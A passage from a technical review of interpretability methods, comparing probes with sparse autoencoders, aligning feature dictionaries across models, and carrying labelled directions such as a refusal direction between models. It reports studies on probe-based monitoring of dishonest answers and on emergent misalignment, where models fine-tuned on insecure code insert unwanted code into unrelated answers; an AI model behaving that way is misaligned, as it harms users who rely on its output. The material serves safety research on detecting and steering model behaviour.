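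Later work has mostly supported the negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a negative result from Google DeepMind on a safety-relevant task and a finding that random features match trained SAEs on sparse probing. If random features can fit a set of labels, a good fit is weak evidence that a feature represents the concept. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that clearly beats earlier SAEs on one set of benchmarks but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets.

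Some studies do favour SAEs, including one discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues in which SAE classifiers outperformed probes on the last token's activations. A weak baseline may explain part of such a result. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes use all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use all tokens too. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters but may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in other ways.

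In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, including correlated and hierarchical ones. None of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, and SAEs did poorly at probing here too. Because every concept in these data has its own direction by construction, the SAEs' shortfall comes from how they learn and read the features. Probes have weaknesses too, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of known concepts.

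### How many examples, and of what kinds

When a behaviour is rare, positive examples are the limiting factor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positives, with either equally few negatives or all available negatives. Using all the negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam detection (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 for detecting dishonest answers (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUC.

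They also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. The probes had apparently learned the style of the generated messages. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so a handful of examples may not be enough for a subtle form of misbehaviour.

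The number of examples needed also depends on how many kinds of input a concept covers. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts on machine-written conversations and tested them on 14 datasets. To achieve half the possible improvement, a probe typically needed 22 examples to detect either high-stakes situations or harmful replies, but 164 to detect whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Within a single kind of conversation, the three concepts needed similar numbers of examples, from 7 to 11 each.

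The difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction following, where the kinds included unjustified refusals and contradictions of a supplied document, the corresponding AUC was only 0.80. Checkervarty therefore recommends listing the kinds of input a concept covers, generating some of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one works on the others. The same check would be useful before naming a feature. It would have shown that the living-room feature should be labelled "living room, in English".

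Someone has to think of a concept before a probe can be trained to detect it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUC above 0.91 on new datasets, but warns that overlooked concepts leave blind spots. A dictionary can contain features nobody thought to look for, which is a reason to keep naming its features even when probes are better detectors.

### Labels from an annotated dataset

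Existing datasets can provide labels for many features at once. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as cooking, law and physics. Users tag their posts by topic, so the posts needed no extra labelling. The SAEs came from two layers of Gemma 2 9B and had about 131,000 features each.

For every feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share exceeded some threshold. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the one with the best score. The score is a version of F1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. This version doesn't depend on how common the tag is:

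score = 2h / (1 + h + 999g),

where h is the share of tagged posts that the feature detects and g is the share of untagged posts that it wrongly selects. The 999 comes from calculating F1 as if one post in a thousand had the tag. A feature that detects 90% of tagged posts and selects 1% of the others scores only 0.15, while one that detects 50% and selects 0.05% scores 0.50.

This strictness compensates for missing tags. A user who mentions Europe in a post about doctoral applications may not tag it "Europe", so a correct Europe feature will seem wrong on that post. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a heavy penalty on false alarms favours high thresholds, which select posts that are mainly about the topic and therefore more likely to have the tag.

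They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts, because scores based on a few examples varied too much. They also excluded features with little measurable influence on the model's output. Of the remaining feature-tag pairs, they kept the 50 with the highest scores. To check a label, they fixed its feature at a high value while the model answered 20 unrelated instructions, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers included the topic. The topic appeared almost as reliably as when they asked for it in the prompt. Randomly chosen features, tested with their published, machine-written labels, did much worse. Leaving out the influence filter made only a modest difference, so agreement with the tags was on its own a good guide to what a feature does.

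At 50 pairs per forum, the 11 forums would give at most 550 labelled features per layer. That is more than percolation needed in the example with 16,384 features, but these features would be concentrated in a few subjects and make up only 0.4% of the dictionary. The minimum of 50 posts also excludes rare topics. People don't tag their own posts as deceptive, so many safety-relevant features would first need an annotated dataset.

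## Choosing between a linear map and graph matching

Verifying features one at a time and finding them with labelled texts both produce a set of anchors between two dictionaries. Graph matching uses the anchors to compare relations between features, such as which ones fire together. One can instead fit a linear map from one activation space to the other, use it to translate the direction of any labelled feature, and look for the nearest feature in the target. The closest measured comparison of the two approaches comes from word translation, where each anchor is a word with its known translation.

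### Fitting a rotation

Suppose the m anchors have vectors x₁, …, xₘ in one space and y₁, …, yₘ in the other, each with d numbers. The simplest map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) describes the usual way to find it, the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to choose the matrix Q that minimises

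‖Qx₁ − y₁‖² + … + ‖Qxₘ − yₘ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

This problem has an exact solution, Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀ over all anchors. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses a version that also works when the second space has more dimensions than the first.

Each anchor fixes where one direction goes, but the rest of the space can still turn around that direction, as a globe held at its poles can still spin. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) proves that d linearly independent anchors determine the rotation, while r anchors leave (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 free parameters. With d − 1 anchors, the only thing left undetermined is a possible reflection. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free parameters, and 100 anchors leave 19,900 of them. The fitted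 map is then reliable within the 100 dimensions that the anchors span and arbitrary in the other 200.

Noise increases the number of anchors needed. The error of the fitted rotation is roughly proportional to σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the noise, so halving the error takes four times as many anchors. This assumes that the anchors point in varied directions. *Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that anchors that lie close to a line or cluster around one point leave much of the rotation poorly determined, even when there are far more than d of them. A thousand anchors about software bugs might therefore do little to determine the map for features about deception.

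With fewer than d anchors, a method needs other evidence, such as the items with no known partner. Graph matching uses these items from the start, for example by comparing cosines within each space, which don't depend on the rotation.

### Translating words with 100 to 4,000 anchors

Marchisio, Park and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Euclidean vs. Graph-Based Framing for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, compared Procrustes with SGM, the optimisation method that keeps the anchors fixed. They used 300-dimensional word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They took about 4,900 English–German and 4,100 Russian–English word pairs from dictionaries of common words, used the most frequent words as anchors, and tested on the rest. For Procrustes, they rotated each word's vector and picked the nearest word in the other language, with a correction for words that are close to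 too many others. For SGM, they weighted the edge between two words in the same language by the cosine of their vectors.

This table gives the percentage of test words for which the first guess was correct:

| Anchors | Procrustes, English–German | Procrustes, Russian–English | SGM, English–German | SGM, Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
| 200 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
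| 500 | 44.9 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| 1,000 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 67.1 |
| 4,000 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 | 89.3 |

Procrustes improves most between 200 and 500 anchors, as expected with 300 dimensions. SGM already gets about half the words right with 100 anchors. The last row exaggerates SGM's advantage because SGM matches words one-to-one, so with 4,000 anchors it only had to pair the 84 remaining Russian words with the 84 remaining English ones.

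The comparison changes if an expert will check a shortlist. With 1,000 English–German anchors, the five nearest words after a Procrustes rotation included the right translation 79.6% of the time. Ten runs of SGM from random starting points included it only 57.1% of the time, because they mostly produced the same matches, with about 1.2 different candidates per word. With 100 anchors, SGM's shortlists included the right translation 53.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for Procrustes.

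Procrustes can also learn from unpaired words when run repeatedly. Marchisio and colleagues translated in both directions, added the pairs on which the two directions agreed to the anchors, and fitted the rotation again. Starting from 100 anchors, ten rounds raised accuracy from 3.6% to 61.3% in English–German and brought it to 62.4% in Russian–English. The same procedure barely helped SGM, which reached 47.2% and 51.6%, because SGM cannot correct a wrong match once it becomes an anchor. Feeding back random subsets of the matches, which gives SGM a chance to drop its mistakes, raised these scores to 50.2% and 56.3%.

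In another simulation, a person approved only the correct matches in each round, which raised repeated Procrustes to 66.1% in English–German and 71.0% in Russian–English. But that person might have to judge up to 9,600 proposals in the first English–German round alone, a lot of work for a gain of five to nine points.

Finally, they alternated between the two methods, passing each one's agreed matches to the other. With 100 anchors, this beat the best result without the simulated person by only 0.1 points in English–German and 1.3 in Russian–English, and it scored lower than the runs with that person's help. With 2,000 anchors, the gains were 4.5 and 4.9 points. Taking the final answer from Procrustes worked better when there were few anchors, and taking it from SGM worked better when there were many.

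### Starting from 25 anchors

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (Marchisio, Saad-Eldin and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 40 language pairs and added a variant of SGM called GOAT. When several one-to-one namings score equally well, SGM moves towards an arbitrary one, while GOAT can move towards a mixture of them. GOAT finds this mixture by optimal transport, which works out the most efficient way to move weight from one set of points to another.

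Averaged over the 32 pairs that include English, the percentages of correct first guesses were:

| Anchors | Procrustes | SGM | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 36 | 42 |
| 200 | 14 | 47 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 56 | 56 |
| 2,000 | 58 | 62 | 62 |

Accuracy varies a lot between languages, which the averages don't show. From English to Vietnamese, GOAT got 0.4% right with 25 anchors, 22.9% with 75 and 30.2% with 100. Accuracy can jump once there are enough anchors, as with percolation.

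From English to Chinese and Japanese, graph matching was worse than Procrustes even with many anchors. With 1,000 anchors, Procrustes translated 47.8% of Japanese words correctly, compared with 35.6% for SGM and 27.4% for GOAT, the two graph-matching methods. Judging by their eigenvalues, the Chinese and Japanese word graphs were also the least similar to the English one. With 200 anchors, this eigenvalue dissimilarity had a correlation of about −0.7 with GOAT's accuracy across languages, but only −0.06 to −0.28 with Procrustes's. Eigenvalues don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, so they can be compared before any anchors are verified. Comparing the eigenvalues of two feature graphs could therefore give an early warning that graph matching is likely to fail.

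The order of the methods matters most when anchors are scarce. From Bosnian to English with 25 anchors, starting with GOAT and finishing with repeated Procrustes got 61.5% right, while the reverse order got 0.6%. From English to Chinese, GOAT alone got only 7.9% right, but following it with repeated Procrustes raised this to 52.7%. With few anchors, it therefore makes sense to use graph matching to find initial matches and a linear map to improve them.

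### Describing items by their similarity to the anchors

A third approach avoids both the map and the search over namings. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, replace an item's vector x with its list of cosines to the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ)).

They make the same list in the other space with the anchors' counterparts, then compare the two lists directly. This is a graded form of witness counting in which each anchor contributes a number instead of a yes or no. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a space leaves the lists unchanged, but shifting it changes them, so both spaces need to be centred first.

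Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of English word vectors, fastText and Word2Vec, which shared about 20,000 words. With 300 random anchors, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. Without anchors, it was nearly zero.

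More anchors generally helped when the underlying model stayed fixed. In tests with image models, performance dropped most for the one model whose vectors had more dimensions than there were anchors. The choice of anchors made less difference. Random words, frequent words, words near the centres of clusters and words chosen to be as far apart as possible all gave similar results, though the far-apart words were best at retrieving the right match. But repeating one anchor many times makes the lists useless.

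The anchors don't have to come from the same kind of text as the task. In another test, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews and applied it to Spanish ones. It scored 82.8 out of 100 with translated reviews as anchors and 78.5 with 768 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, compared with 43.7 for the original vectors. This worked because the language models that produced the vectors could represent both kinds of text well.

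All of this relies on the two spaces having similar angles. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that independently trained networks have similar angles because they have to make the same distinctions in the same kind of data, even though their coordinates differ arbitrarily. But Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* that networks can predict the behaviour of physical systems accurately and still have poorly aligned relative representations. This was most common among transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Labels may therefore not carry over to a new model, even if it performs well. Kucukahmetler and colleagues also cite a finding that simple linear maps can do as well as anchor-based methods.

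### Making a few pairs go further

Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, reduced the number of known pairs by an order of magnitude. For the two sets of English word vectors, they started with 15 known pairs and aimed for 300:

1. Choose 285 more words at random in the first space. Represent their unknown counterparts in the second space by random vectors.
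2. Compute relative representations in both spaces from all 300 anchors, and use optimal transport to estimate which words correspond.
3. Adjust the 285 vectors so that the representations of corresponding words agree better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 250 times, then replace each vector with the nearest real word.

The 15 pairs alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 to 0.15. Bootstrapping raised it to 0.99 in both directions, slightly better than with 300 true pairs. This was an easy case because both spaces contained the same English words. In a harder test, a classifier trained on English product reviews and applied to Spanish ones scored 0.44 with 15 pairs, 0.48 after bootstrapping and 0.51 with 300 pairs.

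Newer work applies the same principle to images and text. CLIP, which places both in one space, was trained on hundreds of millions of image–caption pairs. *SOTAlign* (2026) fits a linear map on a few pairs and uses it to estimate the similarity between many unpaired images and texts. It then trains encoders for both on these estimates and the true pairs. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) uses 100 to 500 pairs. It matches a pool of unpaired examples by optimal transport, then trains two compact encoders to reproduce that matching, so new examples don't require another search.

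### Matching without any anchors

Graph matching can sometimes work from the geometry alone. From English to Spanish, GOAT got 62.4% of words right with no anchors, almost the same as with 25. From English to French, it got less than 1% right with no anchors, but 25 anchors also brought it to 62.4%. Even if the geometry of two spaces is similar enough, the search can settle on a wrong matching, and a small number of anchors can prevent this.

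Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, studied this problem with images and words. For each class, such as "cat" or "airplane", they averaged the vectors of many images from a vision model and of several phrases from a language model. They looked for the pairing of image classes with words that made the distances between image vectors best match the distances between word vectors. With ten classes there are 3.6 million possible pairings, few enough to check them all. The pairing found with the best vision model was correct for 80% of the classes on one dataset and 100% on another, compared with an average of 10% for random pairing.

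Accuracy depended on finding the best pairing. In one comparison with ten classes, the solver of Schnaus and colleagues always found the best pairing and labeled every class correctly. FAQ, the algorithm that SGM extends with anchors, never found it and averaged 38% accuracy.

Larger problems were much harder. Matching was often accurate with fewer than 40 classes, but Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to select sets of classes whose distances agreed well. Matching would probably be less accurate on an arbitrary set of 40, and someone who doesn't know the true pairing can't select classes this way. The solver's running time also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from 40 classes to 16,384 features would multiply it by more than 11 trillion.

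Translating individual inputs without pairs has worked at a larger scale. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns from unpaired texts to convert one text-embedding model's vectors into another's. For one pair of models, the closest match among about 8,000 candidates was the right text 99% of the time. An optimal-transport baseline almost never found the right text. The test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) presents a simpler version that uses linear transformations.

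### From words and images to model features

The most useful result for model features is that unnamed items can make up for missing anchors, through either graph matching or refitting a linear map. The number of anchors needed transfers less well. The word vectors have 300 dimensions, while GPT-2's activations have 768 and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so fitting a rotation from feature anchors alone would take many more anchors.

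Language models have a large advantage over word vectors because two models can process the same text. Each passage then gives a pair of activations, without anyone needing to know what either means. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* fits its rotation this way, using unlabeled images. A few books provide far more pairs than a model has dimensions, so one could fit the map between two language models without any verified features and keep those for checking the result. Having pairs also makes unpaired translation unnecessary in most cases. Graph matching is more useful when the two models can't both process the same text, for example because someone has kept an old dictionary and its labels but can no longer run the model.

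The word experiments were easier than matching features, partly because every test word came from a bilingual dictionary and so had a counterpart. Many SAE features have none, and the Wikipedia test showed how much this can hurt SGM, so the percentages for words are probably higher than they would be for features. Procrustes handles merged features better than SGM because it can assign two labels to the same target feature.

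The test words were also common, drawn from the 5,000 most frequent in each source language. Rare words tend to have less accurate vectors, and the same may be true of features that rarely fire, including some safety-relevant ones.

Cosines may also carry less information for features than for words. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that most directions in standard SAEs are nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, 95% of cosines between random directions are within about 0.07 of zero, so even small differences between two dictionaries could obscure the pattern of cosines. Graph matching may work better with edges based on which features fire together, but the word experiments didn't test such edges. A sensible test before collecting hundreds of anchors would be to hide some known matches between two SAEs trained on the same layer and count how many each method recovers.

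## Carrying verified labels to another language model

Researchers can fit a linear map between two language models' activations by running both models on the same texts, which requires no human labels. People then need to verify a label in only one model, the reference, and the map translates the labelled direction into the other, the target. In recent experiments this worked almost perfectly for some directions, but only when the texts used to fit the map resembled the texts the direction depended on.

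### Pairing activations and moving directions

Different models usually split the same text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up one to one. The simplest solution is to use only the activation at the last token of each text. Another solution is to take each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text. A more precise method cuts the text at each point where a token ends in every model, and pairs the activations there.

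A direction that changes behaviour when someone adds it to the activations goes through the map from reference to target. A detector, which scores activations, needs the opposite map. To score a target activation h with a reference detector w, one translates h back into the reference and takes the dot product there:

w · (Nh) = (Nᵀw) · h,

where N is the map from target to reference and constants are left out. The carried detector is therefore Nᵀw. An SAE feature has both parts, because its encoder detects and its decoder writes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the two maps to move whole SAEs between models of the same family. The moved SAEs rebuilt the target's activations less well than SAEs trained there, but starting from a moved SAE saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to train a good one.

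Detectors carry over to another model better than steering directions do. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 neutral texts. Carried detectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors. Carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that gap arises because the detectors scored close to the maximum, where differences look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the detectors still did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

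### A refusal direction in 11 models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested how much the choice of texts matters. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target. Their main example was the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The test had four steps:

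1. Run both models on a set of prompts and fit a map from source to target by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
2. Translate the source's activations on the 256 instructions that define its refusal direction, and take the difference of the averages again.
3. Add the result to the target's activations on 64 other harmless prompts and count the refusals.
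4. Divide the increase in refusals by the increase that the target's own direction causes at the same strength.

The final ratio, called recovery, is 100% if the carried direction works as well as the target's own. For refusal there were 100 pairs, because Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so it couldn't serve as a target.

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on 600 arithmetic problems recovered 2%, about the same as random directions. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was given a direction carried over from Qwen2.5-7B and asked for three jobs in computer programming. It answered normally when the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, but said it couldn't help when the harmful and harmless prompts were added.

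The 32 prompts were used in addition to the 5,400 questions. The only test without ordinary questions used 512 harmful and harmless prompts and recovered 101% of the effect. A small sample can also give a poor result by chance. Of 500 runs with 32 added prompts, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, but the weakest recovered 44%. Most of the weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target. Its own refusal direction has a small effect, so a few more or fewer refusals change the percentage recovered a lot.

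Model size made little difference once the map included the right prompts. The refusal direction of a model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% in one with 70 billion, and the larger model's direction recovered 96% in the smaller one.

However, carrying the refusal direction saved no human work. Someone still had to choose 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and a direction built from those prompts in the target itself recovered 97%. Carrying a direction did save work for concepts that are harder to find. Armstrong and colleagues also used 50 labelled questions to build a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, then carried it to the target using 200 unlabelled questions from ARC, a set of science questions. On ARC, the carried direction recovered 88% of the accuracy gain from the target's own direction, while the best direction they could find in the target without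 labels did worse than no direction at all. They estimated that the carried direction was equivalent to about 25 labelled questions in the target. A sentiment detector carried with ten unlabelled reviews was nine percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

### Measuring coverage

Ridge regression shrinks the map along directions in which the fitting texts hardly vary. To see the effect on a labelled direction, split it into components a₁, a₂, … along the main directions of variation in the source's activations, and let sᵢ be the total squared variation of the fitting texts along direction i. If the penalty has strength λ, the map keeps a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of component i. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the length of what remains divided by the original length:

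c = √(Σ aᵢ² (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σ aᵢ²).

Suppose a direction has two equal components. If the texts vary a lot along the first (s = 99λ) and hardly at all along the second (s = λ/9), the map keeps 99% of the first and 10% of the second. The score is about 0.70, and the carried direction is almost entirely the first component.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this limits the error if the true relation between the two models is linear. The angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

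sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and is larger when the true relation shrinks the labelled direction more than others. In the best case (κ = 1), a score of 0.995 limits the angle to about 6 degrees, while 0.88 allows about 28.

This table gives average recovery, with the average coverage score in brackets. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
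|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% (0.46) | −66% (0.31) | 15% (0.32) |
| Ordinary questions | 54% (0.88) | 16% (0.58) | 77% (0.64) |
| Plus similar texts from other datasets | 88% (0.96) | 73% (0.77) | 82% (0.73) |
| Plus all texts from the task | 102% (0.995) | 88% (0.83) | 98% (0.93) |

The ARC column shows that the data used to fit the map needs to include the format a label depends on. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but the map was fitted only on questions, and the correctness direction depends on activations for a question followed by a candidate answer. A map fitted on a large general corpus could similarly miss a label that depends on an unusual format, such as a long chain of tool calls.

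Across more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage generally went with higher recovery. Refusal runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But no single cut-off applies everywhere, since a score of 0.64 was enough for 77% recovery on TruthfulQA. The score also doesn't show which source model is best for a given target. To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues inserted translated activations into the target on ordinary prompts and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery with the ordinary map from 54% to 67%.

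The score requires no labels from the target model, so one could calculate it for every verified feature before carrying any labels over. If a feature scores badly, one could use the reference model's SAE to find texts on which the feature fires and add them to the fitting data without any human work. But this goes beyond the evidence, because Armstrong and colleagues tested only directions built from averages, and they warn that SAE features may need a different kind of map.

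Coverage also explains why maps failed in an earlier study, where they had to extrapolate to a kind of text they had not been fitted on. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) fitted maps on TruthfulQA and applied them to arithmetic problems. The average R² was −3.83, much worse than predicting the same average activation every time. The paper concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate subspaces. In the later study, one map fitted on nine kinds of text, including TruthfulQA and arithmetic, predicted each about as well as a map fitted on that kind alone, with an average R² of 0.47. A map fitted on eight of the nine had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth.

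### Using a labelled dictionary as an atlas

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, carried labels from an actual SAE. Their reference, or atlas, was a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran Gemma and several other models on the same 500,000 sequences, about 15 million tokens, and recorded the highest activation of each feature or unit in each sequence. They used these activations to compute a map that describes every unit of the new model as a combination of atlas features, so the new model doesn't need its own SAE.

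Orthogonal Procrustes, the rotation from the previous section, was the best overall of the five ways of making the map. One test measured how well a single atlas feature, once translated, still picked out the same texts. Its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86 for all the models and layers tested. Average precision, which is higher when the right texts are at the top of the list, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 by chance. So a carried label usually points to the right region, but many of the top texts are wrong.

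A retrieval test gave much better results. For each of 454 units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model wrote 20 sentences matching the unit's description. Puri and colleagues ran these through the atlas, translated the average result and ranked the units by similarity to it. With the rotation, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, so the right unit almost always came first. But this test was easier because they had kept only units with reliable descriptions whose sentences activated them strongly. The chance level of 0.015 also indicates that they ranked only those 454 units, rather than the thousands in the layer.

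The ranking of the methods depended on the amount of data:

| Shared sequences | Rotation | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The failure of linear regression seems to conflict with *Thinking in Different Spaces*, where ridge regression worked and a rotation did worse than a map fitted on shuffled pairs. But the experiments differ, since Puri and colleagues used regression without a penalty, started from thousands of sparse features, and scored rankings instead of predicted activations. Someone carrying labels to another model should therefore compare maps on a few known matches instead of relying on either result.

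The steering test used directions for ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, built from example texts. Each direction was built once in Llama itself and once in the atlas, and the atlas versions were then translated. Another language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept. A score of 100 would mean that all text not already about the concept came to express it. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own directions scored 37.8, the translated ones 32.2 and random ones about 2.5. In the worst layer, the translated directions scored 14 points lower than Llama's own.

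An automated pipeline wrote the labels that Puri and colleagues used, although they describe the atlas as human-labelled. The experiments therefore show how well the map preserves a feature, and a wrong label would carry over as well as a right one.

### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start, so that each feature has the same number and label in all of them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training requires each model's activations to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. Training selects the active features using all the models together half the time and a single model the other half, so that the SAE later works with only one model running. On average, the shared dictionary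 explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs.

In the test of the labels, a language model described each feature. A description was kept if it was clear in at least one model, meaning that texts written to match it activated the feature. The same descriptions were then scored on all four models for clarity and three other properties: whether the feature responds to natural texts about the concept (responsiveness), whether it responds only to them (purity), and whether changing it makes the model write about the concept (faithfulness).

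| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in models where the label is clear | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| In all four models | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The descriptions lose some accuracy but remain useful. The second row includes the models in which the label passed, so the averages for the other models are lower than shown. Only 17% of descriptions were clear enough in any model to enter this comparison. Writing a separate description for each model and using the clearest raised this share to 30%.

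Faithfulness was low even in the models where the labels were clear, and it was the least consistent measure across models. The correlation between a feature's clarity in one model and its clarity in another was 0.93, but for faithfulness it was only 0.37. As in Sadeghi and Becker's results, the models differ less in when a feature is active than in what it does.

A new model can be added later without changing the dictionary or its labels. Ognev and colleagues train only an encoder and a decoder for it, on unlabelled text. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from a different developer, the new encoder and decoder explained as much variance as an SAE trained on that model alone. They also tried a linear alignment like that of Puri and colleagues on two other models, where it explained only about 70% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. But the texts that activated each feature most strongly were nearly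 the same with either method. If the aim is only to recognise where a label applies, the linear map may be enough, and it takes fewer resources.

### Carried directions that did no better than random ones

The strongest negative result concerns misalignment, so it is the closest to the labels that matter for safety. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction by taking the difference between its average activations before and after this training. Subtracting this direction reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

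Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of answers with unwanted code, by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length had at least half as much effect, so the carried directions seem to have worked mainly by disturbing the model.

The length of the carried directions may be part of the reason. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions had almost no effect when they were as long as the model's own direction, but large effects when they were as long as a carried one. The carried directions were presumably much longer, and a strong enough push in any direction will stop a model from writing code. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction at the same strength. Their measure was also harder to satisfy by accident, because a disturbed model is unlikely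 to produce a fluent refusal.

Poor coverage is another possible cause. Syed used 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations, and appears to have fitted the maps on the models before the insecure-code training. If so, the fitting data contained none of the misaligned activations that the maps had to translate. Nobody has repeated the experiment with better coverage, so it is unclear whether a misalignment direction can carry over as well as a refusal direction does.

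Other failures are harder to explain. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports on six directions for reasoning behaviours, such as self-correction, carried into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four had no measurable relation to their behaviours in that model. Steering with four of the directions at nine strengths produced no steady change in accuracy, length or behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues carried directions from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B to switch the language of a response. For some languages, these directions worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, but for others they hardly worked.

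A high success rate for carried directions shows little if a baseline does almost as well. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models, in which the success rate was 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for the targets' own directions, and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. When the scores are this close to the baseline, it is hard to distinguish a good map from a bad one.

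### Concepts that only the target has

Carried labels can't cover a concept that the reference lacks. For example, Armstrong and colleagues didn't test refusal in base models, which have had no instruction training, because those models don't refuse reliably. A dictionary labelled on a base model might therefore have no feature for refusal, however carefully people had checked it.

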